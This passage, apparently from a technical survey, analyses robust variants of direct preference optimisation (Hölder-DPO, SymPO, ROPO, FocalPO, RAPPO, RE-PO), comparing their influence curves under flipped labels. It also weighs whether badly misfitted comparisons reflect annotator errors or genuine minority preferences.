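Letting influence fall to zero is easiest to defend when the model is mostly right. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, about 99% of the labels at a margin of −6 are flips, and DPO gives each of them almost its maximum weight. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, call this weighting aggressive and argue that it amplifies noise. Fujisawa and colleagues set a stricter standard, that training on a heavily contaminated dataset should give the same parameters as training on the clean one. rDPO does not meet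 this standard, because the bound on its error grows with the flip rate.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, give a reason for reducing the weight on misranked pairs that does not depend on label errors. They cite the finding in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model ranks wrongly before training. If so, DPO's heavy weight on those pairs achieves little. The risk of rejecting such labels is that, when the model is wrong, training discards the evidence that could correct it.

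### Hölder-DPO and the density-power divergence

DPO fits the model to the labels by minimising a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In practice, it minimises the average of $-\log p$, where $p = \sigma(m)$ is the model's probability for the recorded label. Since $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, a single very improbable label can add a lot to the loss.

Fujisawa and colleagues' method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the KL divergence with the density-power divergence, which Basu and colleagues introduced to statistics in 1998. For a model $q$, and leaving out a constant, it equals

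$$-(1+\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[q^{\gamma}\big] + \gamma \int q^{1+\gamma}.$$

The first term still rewards the model for giving the observed data a high probability. But $q^\gamma$ cannot fall below zero, so the penalty is limited to a fixed amount even when the model gives an observation zero probability. On its own, the first term would favour overconfident models, and the second term corrects for this. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the method becomes DPO.

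The name comes from the Hölder divergence, a broader family that includes this one. Fujisawa and colleagues also considered another member, the pseudo-spherical score. It is just as robust but is unaffected by the model's overall scale, which they need to estimate the flip rate.

Their influence theorem follows the same steps as the derivation for DPO. Only the first term of the divergence involves the data, so a flipped pair affects the optimum only through the slope of $\sigma(m)^\gamma$. Its influence is therefore proportional to

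$$\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m,$$

which is DPO's expression multiplied by $\sigma(m)^\gamma$. At the default $\gamma = 2$, the extra factor is 0.014 at a margin of −2 and 0.000006 at −6, and it goes to zero as the misfit grows.

The proof also assumes that the gradients of the log-probabilities are bounded, which limits leverage. Yang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, treats leverage as the main danger and rejects pairs on that basis instead. A flip only reverses the sign of the feature difference between two responses, so the damage it could do can be computed before training, whatever the label. Yang's method removes the $K$ pairs with the highest potential damage. Removing them does some harm even when every label is correct, and Yang bounds that harm separately from the effect of the remaining flips.

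Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *α-DPO*, also replace the KL divergence, in their case to train image generators, and state that the new divergence bounds the influence of outliers. Bounding the influence is a weaker property than sending it to zero.

### Large flip rates and the tail-contamination assumption

An influence function describes the effect of a vanishingly small share of bad data, but Fujisawa and colleagues want to handle flip rates of up to 40%. They therefore assume tail contamination, meaning that the average of $\sigma(m)^\gamma$ over the flipped pairs is close to zero near the true parameters. The flipped pairs then contribute almost nothing to the first term of the objective, however many there are.

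The assumption is more plausible when the comparisons are clear-cut. With $\gamma = 2$, a flipped pair contributes 0.000006 if its true margin is 6, 0.014 if it is 2, and 0.14 if it is 0.5. An evenly matched pair contributes 0.25 whether or not its label is flipped. The assumption also applies only near the right answer. When training starts, all margins are zero and every flipped pair contributes 0.25, so the assumption does not guarantee that training will get close to the right answer.

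If the assumption holds, the method can also estimate the flip rate. Without the flipped pairs, the data look like the clean distribution multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model by an adjustable factor $\xi$ and let the divergence choose it. Setting the derivative with respect to $\xi$ to zero gives

$$\xi = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\sigma(m)^\gamma]}{\int \sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}},$$

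and $1-\xi$ should be the flip rate.

They consider the integral intractable, because they take it over all possible prompts and responses, and replace it with an average over the training data. This creates a problem. Raising a probability to a higher power makes it smaller, so the ratio now always exceeds 1 and the estimated flip rate is negative. Their remedy is to multiply the ratio by the average probability. Writing a bar for an average over the dataset, the final estimate is

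$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\overline{p}\;\cdot\;\overline{p^{\gamma}}}{\overline{p^{1+\gamma}}}.$$

(The paper takes the minimum of this and zero, which would always be zero. It must mean the maximum.)

The formula is exact if the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0. Otherwise, it measures how much the fitted probabilities vary, so if they are all equal, the estimate is zero whatever the true flip rate. The table applies the formula with $\gamma = 2$ to simple datasets in which the model is exactly right about which response is better.

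| Dataset | True flip rate | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs have a fitted margin of ±1 | 20% | 11% |
| All pairs have a fitted margin of ±2 | 20% | 17% |
| All pairs have a fitted margin of ±6 | 20% | 20% |
| Honest Bradley-Terry labels, reward difference of 2 | 0% | 10% |
| Half the pairs evenly matched, half nearly certain | 0% | 17% |

In the last two rows, the estimator counts ordinary disagreement and close calls as errors. Fujisawa and colleagues estimated a flip rate of about 25% on the unmodified HH-RLHF dataset. This agrees with earlier reports of inconsistent labels, but the formula therefore cannot show how much of the 25% comes from mistakes.

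Tests with artificial flips gave mixed results. When GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, the estimated flip rate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and too low above it. At a true rate of 40%, the estimate was 24% with $\gamma = 2$, 41% with $\gamma = 6$ and 44% with $\gamma = 8$, so its accuracy depended on the choice of $\gamma$. On a dialogue dataset, the estimates were nearly perfect at every flip rate. GPT-4 had written the winning responses in that dataset, which probably made the pairs easy to tell apart and the margins large.

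### The loss that Hölder-DPO minimises in practice

The same replacement of the integral by an average also changes the training objective. The loss for one pair, as implemented, is

$$f(m) = -(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma} + \gamma\,\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}.$$

The slope of $\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, so the influence curve is

$$w(m) = \gamma(1+\gamma)\big[\sigma(m)^{\gamma} - \sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}\big]\sigma(-m) = \gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-m)^2.$$

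This expression has a second factor of $\sigma(-m)$, which the theorem's does not. At $\gamma = 2$, the weights at margins of −6, −2, 0 and 2 are 0.00004, 0.066, 0.375 and 0.066. The extra factor is close to 1 for badly misfitted pairs, so the curve still redescends. The factor mostly reduces the weight of pairs that the model already fits well.

With $\gamma = 1$, the loss is one that statisticians already knew. Completing the square gives

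$$f(m) = \sigma(m)^2 - 2\sigma(m) = \big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2 - 1 = \frac{1}{(1+e^{m})^2} - 1,$$

which is the Savage loss minus 1, one of the unused candidates on Tang and colleagues' 2024 list. They took it from a 2008 paper on classification, and noted that it had proved robust to outliers.

The Savage loss is the squared error of the predicted probability, which forecasters call the Brier score. It is a proper loss, so with repeated votes on one pair it gives the same estimate as DPO, and random flips shrink both estimates equally. A redescending influence curve therefore does not guarantee that random flips leave the estimate unchanged.

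With $\gamma = 2$, the default, something different happens. Write $p$ for $\sigma(m)$, so that $f(m) = 2p^3 - 3p^2$. Reversing the label replaces $p$ with $1-p$, and the two losses add up to

$$f(m) + f(-m) = 2\big[p^3 + (1-p)^3\big] - 3\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big].$$

The first bracket equals $1 - 3p(1-p)$ and the second equals $1 - 2p(1-p)$. The terms in $p(1-p)$ cancel, and the sum is −1 at every margin. A loss with a constant sum of this kind is called symmetric, and random flips leave its best model unchanged.

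This property of Hölder-DPO comes from how it approximates the integral. If the model only has to predict the label of a comparison, the integral can be computed exactly as a sum over the label's two possible values, $\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma} + \sigma(-m)^{1+\gamma}$. The implemented loss contains only the first term. With both terms and $\gamma = 2$, the loss is $3\,\sigma(-m)^2 - 1$, which is again the Savage loss up to scale and an additive constant. The exact version would therefore be a proper loss, and random flips would shrink its estimates as they do DPO's. So the method's resistance to large random flip rates may come more from omitting the second term than from the divergence.

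### Why random flips do not change the minimiser of a symmetric loss

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose training on symmetric losses directly, under the name SymPO. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if

$$\ell(m) + \ell(-m) = K$$

for some constant $K$. They recommend two such losses, the sigmoid loss $\sigma(-m)$ and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1 and is flat elsewhere. Their influence curves are

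$$w_{\text{sigmoid}}(m) = \sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m), \qquad w_{\text{ramp}}(m) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 & |m| < 1 \\ 0 & |m| > 1. \end{cases}$$

The ramp in the paper's sample code is steeper than the one in its formula and cuts off at ±0.5. Dr. DPO at its default setting has the same minimiser as the sigmoid loss when the full dataset is one batch.

The robustness proof is short. Suppose each label flips with probability $\varepsilon < \tfrac12$, independently of everything else. The expected loss on a pair with clean margin $m$ is

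$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\big(K - \ell(m)\big) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon K.$$

The average loss over the dataset with flipped labels equals the average loss with clean labels times a positive number, plus a constant. Both losses therefore rank models in the same order and have the same best model. This holds even if the model isn't flexible enough to fit every preference.

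Nishimori and colleagues reach the same result through rDPO's correction. Applied to a symmetric loss with an assumed flip rate $c$, the correction gives $(\ell(m) - cK)/(1-2c)$, which only rescales the original loss and adds a constant. This does not change which model minimizes the loss, so the flip rate does not need to be known. However, symmetric losses cannot recover the size of a reward difference.

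Symmetry and redescent are separate properties. Differentiating the definition of symmetry shows that a loss is symmetric exactly when $w(m) = w(-m)$. The unhinged loss, $1-m$, has a weight of 1 at every margin, so it is symmetric but does not redescend. The Savage loss redescends but is not symmetric. The sigmoid loss, the ramp loss and Hölder-DPO at $\gamma = 2$ have both properties.

The proof is about expected losses, but real datasets are finite. At a flip rate of 40%, the useful part of the loss shrinks to a fifth of its original size, while the chance variation in the labels does not shrink with it. Nishimori and colleagues trained small networks to judge which of two images showed the larger digit, using 10,000 pairs. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 40%, accuracy fell from 91% to 69% with the sigmoid loss, from 78% to 62% with the unhinged loss and from 90% to 58% with the logistic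 loss. The two symmetric losses, sigmoid and unhinged, therefore lost less accuracy than the logistic loss, but flips still harmed them. The unhinged loss did much worse than the sigmoid loss at every flip rate, so a symmetric loss also needs a suitable shape.

The proof also requires every pair to have the same flip rate. If pair $i$ has flip rate $\varepsilon_i$, its loss is weighted by $1-2\varepsilon_i$. For example, if 40% of close calls and 5% of clear cases are flipped, each close call has weight 0.2 and each clear case has weight 0.9. As long as every $\varepsilon_i$ is below one half, a model that can rank every pair correctly still has the same optimum, but a less flexible model may not.

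Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to flip rates that depend on whether the first or the second response was truly better. They argue that this amounts to a single average rate, because swapping the two responses swaps the label. Liang and colleagues make the same claim more briefly. The claim holds if the order of the responses is random, but not in general. Suppose answer A always comes first, 60% of annotators prefer B, and 40% of the votes for B are recorded as votes for A. A then receives 40% + 24% = 64% of the recorded votes, and every symmetric loss ranks it above B.

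Both flip rates in this example, 0 and 40%, are within the range the theorem allows. The failure matters because Nishimori and colleagues' motivating case is an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Randomising the order of the responses does not help there, because the bias depends on which model wrote the response.

### ROPO and FocalPO reject misfitted pairs only in part

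Two other methods lower the influence of badly misfitted pairs without removing it in practice. The table compares their curves with those above, relative to each curve's height at zero.

| Loss | −6 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.00 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.24 |
| FocalPO, $\gamma = 0.05$ | 1.11 | 1.52 | 1 | 0.25 |
| ROPO, $\alpha = 14$ | 0.26 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Savage (Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 1$) | 0.02 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.10 |
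| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.0001 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

ROPO's loss is a mixture of the logistic and sigmoid losses,

$$f(m) = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] + \frac{4\alpha^2}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m),$$

with an influence curve of

$$w(m) = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[1 + \alpha\,\sigma(m)\big].$$

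As the margin falls, the bracket and $\sigma(-m)$ both approach 1, so the weight approaches $4\alpha/(1+\alpha)^2$. At the default $\alpha = 14$ this limit is 0.249, a quarter of the curve's peak. No finite $\alpha$ brings it to zero, so the loss has bounded influence but is not redescending.

Liang and colleagues prove that random flips do not affect the optimum of the sigmoid part, but that optimum assigns each preference a probability of 0 or 1. They keep the logistic part because they want softer probabilities, partly to avoid discriminating against minorities, and because they think heavy weights on misfitted pairs may be useful when the labels are clean. The mixture only partly softens the probabilities. It gives A a win probability of 99.2% on a 90–10 vote and 96.5% on the 74–26 split that random flips produce. In their experiments, a smaller $\alpha$ worked better for dialogue and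 a larger one for summarisation, which they attribute to summarisation being the more objective task.

Between rounds of training, the complete ROPO algorithm discards the pairs with the highest losses, usually 20% of the dataset, so a sufficiently misfitted pair has no influence in the next round. The mixed loss seems to make this filter more accurate. In one summarisation experiment, artificially flipped pairs made up 60% of the pairs with the highest losses under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO.

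FocalPO multiplies DPO's loss by a power of the fitted probability, giving $-p^\gamma \log p$ with $p = \sigma(m)$. Its influence curve is

$$w(m) = p^{\gamma}\,(1-p)\,(1 + \gamma \log p).$$

Liu and colleagues describe FocalPO's weighting as a bell-shaped curve that peaks near a margin of zero. At their setting of $\gamma = 0.05$, however, the peak is at about −2.2, and a pair at −6 still has slightly more influence than one at zero. FocalPO's curve is flatter than DPO's, but it does not favour pairs that the model already ranks correctly over misfitted ones.

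When $p$ falls below $e^{-1/\gamma}$, the last factor of the curve makes the weight negative, so training pushes the model further from the label. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the threshold is $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion, which corresponds to a margin of −20. The Mistral runs used $\beta = 0.01$, so a pair would reach this threshold only after training had shifted the log-odds by 2,000 against its label. The reversal is therefore harmless at this setting, but with $\gamma = 1$ it would start at a probability of 37%.

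FA-DPO, from Xu and colleagues, gives a pair no weight when its estimated flip probability is 50%, and deliberately trains towards the opposite label above that. FocalPO's reversal depends only on the model's own confidence, so it lacks that justification.

FocalPO's weight on badly misfitted pairs falls to zero as a by-product of a numerical fix. Liu and colleagues started with the factor $(1-p)^{-\gamma}$, but it produced numerical errors, so they replaced it with $p^\gamma$ as an approximation. As $p$ approaches 0, which is the case for badly misfitted pairs, the original factor approaches 1 and leaves DPO's weight almost unchanged, while the replacement approaches 0.

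FocalPO nevertheless beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with length-adjusted win rates of 54.7% against 48.2% for a Llama model and 22.5% against 20.6% for a Mistral model. The Llama gain is large for such a modest change in the curve. Liu and colleagues also tested a factor of $1-p$, which emphasises misfitted pairs, and it did worse than DPO. This result is at best weak evidence about misfitted pairs, because the factor mainly reduces the weight of well-fitted pairs. Relative to the weight at a margin of zero, the weight at a margin of 2 falls from 0.24 to 0.07, while the weight at −6 rises only from 2.0 to 2.4.

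### Whether Hölder-DPO was the first redescending preference loss

Fujisawa and colleagues state that Hölder-DPO, published in May 2025, was the first alignment method with the redescending property. Their proof that earlier methods lacked it covers five losses: DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. They misclassify Dr. DPO because of the denominator problem described earlier, and they leave out several other candidates.

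The Savage loss redescends by their own definition, which only requires influence to approach zero as the misfit grows. It is the same loss as Hölder-DPO with $\gamma = 1$, and Tang and colleagues had already listed it in February 2024 and trained summarisation models with it. Chowdhury and colleagues had written down UDPO's redescending likelihood by March 2024, although they rejected it. The sigmoid part of ROPO's loss followed in April. Liang and colleagues analysed it separately but trained with it only as part of the mixture. FocalPO appeared in January 2025, and its weight also goes to zero in the limit, after passing through negative values.

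The claim to be the first redescending preference loss is therefore wrong, but Fujisawa and colleagues seem to have been the first to define the redescending property for preference losses and to prove through an influence function that a loss has it. Tang and colleagues only remarked that the Savage loss was robust, and Liang and colleagues studied how flips change the optimum, not the influence of a single pair.

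## Whether a badly misfitted comparison is an error or a real disagreement

Redescending losses make sense if a badly misfitted label is probably wrong. But the label may be right, or it may come from someone with different tastes, and the appropriate influence curve depends on which explanation is true.

### Three explanations for a large misfit

Suppose a model ranks response A above response B with a margin of 6, but the annotator labeled B as better. The annotator may have clicked the wrong button, in which case the label contains nothing worth learning and its influence should be close to zero.

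Alternatively, the annotator may be right, perhaps because A contains a subtle mistake that the model can't yet detect. A hard case like this should have a lot of influence, as it does under the logistic, squared and exponential losses.

The annotator may also belong to a minority who really prefer B. If the goal is to estimate how many people prefer each response, the logistic curve is appropriate because it makes the fitted probability match the actual split. A developer who wants to protect groups that are rare in the training data would go further and increase the influence of those groups' labels, as KLDPO does.

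A large misfit is more likely to come from a wrong label than from a wrong model prediction if the labels are wrong more often than the model. For example, if everyone agrees on the better response in every pair, 10% of labels are flipped, and the model gives every pair a margin of 6 or −6, then the misfitted labels are those at −6, where the label contradicts the model's ranking. If the model ranks 1% of the pairs wrongly, about 92% of these labels are flips. If it ranks 10% wrongly, half are flips and half are correct labels that could fix the model. At 30%, the share of flips falls to 21%. A redescending curve therefore suits a model that is already more accurate than its labels.

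Minority votes shouldn't normally be this badly misfitted. If the model has learned a 90–10 split, a minority vote has a margin of −2.2. A margin of −6 would require a minority of about 1 in 400. But with one label per pair, a flexible model can become much more confident than people's actual preferences justify, and minority votes on similar pairs then look just like errors.

### FocalPO and the pairs that DPO does not correct

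FocalPO gives badly misfitted pairs somewhat less weight than DPO does. Liu and colleagues compared the two on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, and on Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder ones. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama 8B, SimPO | 53.7 | 47.5 | 33.8 |
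| Llama 8B, FocalPO | 54.7 | 49.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 20.6 | 18.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 21.5 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Mistral 7B, FocalPO | 22.5 | 20.1 | 17.1 |

FocalPO beat DPO on every measure. On Llama, its lead on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.5 points with the length adjustment but only 2.3 without it, so FocalPO's responses were probably shorter. With 500 prompts, the leads on Arena-Hard are small enough to be due to chance.

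The $1-p$ factor mentioned earlier, which emphasises misfitted pairs, did worse than DPO. But it was a much stronger change than FocalPO's, with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.05.

These results provide little evidence about human errors or minority preferences, because no humans labelled the pairs. GPT-4 judged the responses used to train Mistral, and a reward model judged those used to train Llama. A reward model makes no recording errors, yet FocalPO's length-adjusted gain was larger on Llama, so its advantage there must come from something other than rejecting such errors.

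Liu and colleagues' argument that DPO wastes effort on misranked pairs relies on *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. In that paper, Angelica Chen and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on HH-RLHF and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

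However, "wrongly" means something different here. Chen and colleagues call a pair misranked if the model gives the labelled loser a higher probability than the labelled winner. At the start of training, many pairs are misranked, but none is misfitted, because every margin is zero. If the reference model's log-odds favour the loser by $b$, DPO corrects the ranking only once the margin exceeds $\beta b$, so the loss must fall below $-\log\sigma(\beta b)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $b = 20$, the margin has to reach 2 and the loss to fall from 0.69 to 0.13.

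Chen and colleagues found that the margins of the persistently misranked pairs increased during training. DPO was learning from these pairs, but not enough to overcome the reference model's initial preference. As their margins rose above zero, DPO gave them less weight. The finding therefore doesn't support reducing the weight of pairs with negative margins.

It could even support the opposite conclusion. Deng, Feng and Lei argue in *AMaPO* that existing methods give misranked pairs too little corrective signal and waste gradient on pairs that are already correct. But when Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, its ranking accuracy and win rate improved together at first, and then the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept improving. Forcing a model to fit the remaining hard pairs may make its writing worse, even if their labels are correct.

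### RAPPO drops the hardest pairs

*Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats hard pairs as harmful. Its method, RAPPO, splits each training batch by whether the reference model ranks the pair the same way as the label. Among the pairs where the two rankings differ, RAPPO discards the $q$ pairs with the highest loss, and it trains on everything else in the batch. In effect, a pair's influence drops abruptly to zero when its loss is high, but only if the reference model also ranks the pair against its label.

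In a test of sentiment and toxicity with batches of 32, dropping four pairs per batch raised the average reward from 1.55 under DPO to 1.68 and cut toxicity from 6.3% to 2.3%. Dropping eight was less effective. The conference poster also reports that reducing the batch size from 32 to 16 raised the reward of unfiltered SimPO from 1.55 to 1.66, a gain about as large as the filter's. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, RAPPO's helpfulness score was 35% higher than DPO's. Its harmlessness score was 21% lower, which Zhu, Shi and colleagues list among the gains, so lower is presumably better on that scale.

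The RAPPO paper describes the discarded pairs as ambiguous and says that such pairs can dominate the gradient. But RAPPO discards the pairs with the highest losses, and a pair whose responses are about equally good should have a margin near zero and a loss of only about 0.69. RAPPO's success is evidence for rejecting labels that the model strongly disagrees with, at least on these tasks, but it does not show whether those labels were wrong or merely too hard for the model.

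### What cleaning removed from Anthropic's data

Fujisawa and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on human labels. They trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on the unmodified HH-RLHF dataset with Hölder-DPO and estimated that about 25% of the labels were flipped, the figure mentioned earlier. They then removed that share of the pairs, those with the lowest fitted label probabilities, and trained new models on the rest.

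Win rates improved for every method they tried. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data even beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. Removing the worst-fitted pairs once and then using an ordinary loss therefore worked better than giving them little weight throughout training. (The judge, which the paper calls GPT-4, was GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model.)

Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the removed pairs and found that many of the prompts were requests for help with something illegal or unethical, and that both responses complied. In one example, a user wants to know how to take cocaine at a party. The labelled winner reassures the user and begins to explain, while the labelled loser offers pictures and a video. In another, the user wants to hide a camera among someone's belongings, and the labelled loser gives the more specific advice.

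They conclude that these labels are flipped because the more informative response is the more helpful one. But HH-RLHF covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and an annotator who wants to limit harm has good reason to prefer the less informative response. Random misclicks would also be spread over all kinds of prompts, not concentrated on harmful requests. At least in the published examples, the method seems to have detected a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

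The improvement after cleaning doesn't show whether the removed comparisons were errors. Removing errors would raise the win rate, but so would removing labels that follow a criterion the judge weights less, or pairs too hard for a small model. The overall win rate also can't show whether models trained on the cleaned data became more likely to help with harmful requests.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found similar conflicts. It examined 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets and identified several causes, including response format, personal taste and refusals. Annotators disagreed about whether a model should refuse and about which of two refusals was better. The developers of HelpSteer2, a well-known dataset, excluded comparisons with high disagreement before releasing it, which removed the minority's labels before anyone chose a loss function.

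### How repeated labels can separate errors from disagreement

No estimate based on one label per pair can separate error from disagreement without further assumptions. If 66% of the recorded labels for a pair favour A, it could be that 70% of annotators prefer A and each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, or that everyone prefers A and 34% of labels are flipped. Asking the same annotator twice can separate error from disagreement.

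If each annotator judges the pair again without remembering the first answer, the repeat answers distinguish the two cases. In the first, an annotator's two answers agree 82% of the time, while answers from two different annotators agree 55% of the time. In the second, both rates are 55%. By this test, an undecided annotator who answers at random would still count as making errors, but one with a stable minority preference would not.

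### When errors gather among close calls

Most of the analysis so far assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped. Xu and colleagues instead let the flip probability depend on the content and on how the two responses relate. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) flips labels more often when the two compared items are close, and calls this a more realistic noise model.

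Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, use a simple version called α-uncertain noise. If the better response has a true reward lead of $d$, the probability that the label favours the worse one is

$$\eta = 1 - \sigma(\alpha d).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the labels become random guesses.

| True reward lead $d$ | Flip rate, $\alpha = 1$ | Flip rate, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Flip rate, $\alpha = 0.25$ |
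|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 44% | 47% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 38% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 5% | 18% |

Redescending curves are poorly suited to such errors because they suppress the rare flips on clear-cut pairs but keep most of the weight of the common flips on close pairs. With equal numbers of pairs at leads of 0.5, 2 and 6, and $\alpha = 0.5$, about 58% of the flips are on the closest pairs and only 6% on the clearest. If the model has learned the true rewards, a flip on one of the closest pairs has a margin of −0.5, where Hölder-DPO's weight is 88% of its weight at zero. If all pairs also have equal leverage, flips on the closest pairs account for 89% of the total pull of flipped labels under Hölder-DPO, compared with 49% under DPO.

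The logistic loss needs no correction for this kind of noise. With $\alpha = 1$, the flip rate is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator prefers the lower-reward response. With a smaller $\alpha$, the labels still follow a Bradley-Terry model, but with all rewards multiplied by $\alpha$. DPO then shrinks every reward difference by the same factor, and a developer could compensate by lowering $\beta$. (Uniform flips are worse, because they shrink large differences more than small ones.) We can't tell from the data whether these labels are errors or honest disagreement, because both explanations give every label the same probability.

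If flips depend on other features of the responses, the logistic loss can get the ranking wrong too. Luo and colleagues simulated this with skewed features and compared DPO with a likelihood that, like UDPO's, assumes random flips. Averaged over four flip rates up to 40%, using the likelihood instead of DPO reduced the relative estimation error from 0.63 to 0.39 when flips were random, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 when they depended on the features. With feature-dependent flips, the error in the estimate's direction, which determines the ranking, barely fell, from 0.59 to 0.57. At a flip rate of 40%, no method recovered the right direction.

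### RE-PO estimates how reliable each annotator is

A label's credibility can also depend on who gave it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$, the probability that a label from that annotator is correct. Their method alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability that each label is correct, given the current model:

$$\kappa_i = \frac{\eta_k\,\sigma(m_i)}{\eta_k\,\sigma(m_i) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-m_i)}.$$

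It then trains the model on each label with weight $\kappa_i$ and on the reversed label with weight $1-\kappa_i$, and sets the annotator's reliability to the average $\kappa_i$ over that annotator's labels. (In practice, it updates the reliabilities gradually after each batch.)

When RE-PO is applied to DPO, the net pull of a label is

$$\kappa_i\,\sigma(-m_i) - (1-\kappa_i)\,\sigma(m_i) = \kappa_i - \sigma(m_i),$$

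which is UDPO's influence curve with a separate flip rate of $1-\eta_k$ for each annotator.

| Estimated reliability | Margin −6 | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.195 | 0.811 | 0.490 | 0.118 |
| 95% | 0.043 | 0.601 | 0.450 | 0.112 |
| 80% | 0.007 | 0.232 | 0.300 | 0.086 |
| 60% | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.036 |

The effect of a given misfit therefore depends heavily on the annotator's reliability. A surprising label at −2 from a 99% reliable annotator has 16 times the influence of one from a 60% reliable annotator. At 50% a label has no influence, and below 50% it pushes the model the opposite way. Cao and colleagues write that training reverses direction whenever $\kappa_i$ is close to zero, but according to the formula this happens only when reliability is below 50%. The narrower condition is fortunate, because in Luo and colleagues' simulations, reversing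 even a few clean comparisons did more harm than reversing a flipped one did good.

The main experiments used datasets without annotator identities, so Cao and colleagues estimated a single reliability for all labels. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| rDPO | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1 | 39.3 |
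| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Hölder-DPO did slightly better than DPO on one model and slightly worse on the other. RE-PO did clearly better on both, but its 7-point gain on Mistral shrank to between 1.6 and 4.9 points with other starting reliabilities or update speeds.

Some of the labels that RE-PO rejected look like real errors. In one comparison, the task is to classify a text with a single number. Both responses begin with the right number, but the labelled winner continues with a long series of made-up questions and answers, and some of the answers are wrong. RE-PO gave this label a 3.7% chance of being correct, which corresponds to a margin of about −5.5 if the estimated reliability was still at its starting value of 90%.

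Cao and colleagues also trained on MultiPref, which has 227 identified human annotators. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama, and the gains were similar with a different judge model. Because the baseline was plain DPO, the gains may come from the redescending curve and not from distinguishing between annotators. A version with a single reliability shared by all annotators would have been a better baseline.

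Most of the estimated reliabilities on MultiPref were close to 100%, but some were much lower. Cao and colleagues describe the annotators with low reliabilities as noisy. But the method measures only how well an annotator's labels fit the model's preferences, which mostly reflect the majority. An honest annotator who disagrees with the majority on 30% of clear-cut comparisons would get a reliability of about 70%, and the method would give less weight to all of that annotator's labels, including the uncontroversial ones. The proof that RE-PO recovers true reliabilities assumes that the model already matches a single true distribution of preferences, so it does not cover annotators whose preferences follow a different distribution.

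### Minority preferences and influence per annotator

Anonymous labels cannot show how strongly people care. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A by a reward difference of 3 and the other 40% prefer B by 8. About 57% of the labels will favour A, although B has the higher average reward. The labels would split the same way if everyone preferred A by 0.29. Changing the influence curve can't solve this problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, with two types of user, no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average reward without information about the annotators.

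Even a loss that estimates the split correctly does not guarantee that the minority's preferred response will appear in the model's output. Chen and colleagues show that if a share $s$ of annotators prefers A, the ideal DPO model multiplies the reference model's odds for A over B by

$$\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a 60–40 split multiplies the odds of the majority's response by 58, and a 90–10 split multiplies them by 3.5 billion. An initially neutral model would produce the two responses in the same proportions as the votes only if $\beta = 1$. Although the logistic loss preserves minority preferences in the estimated rewards, a small $\beta$ largely removes them from the model's output.

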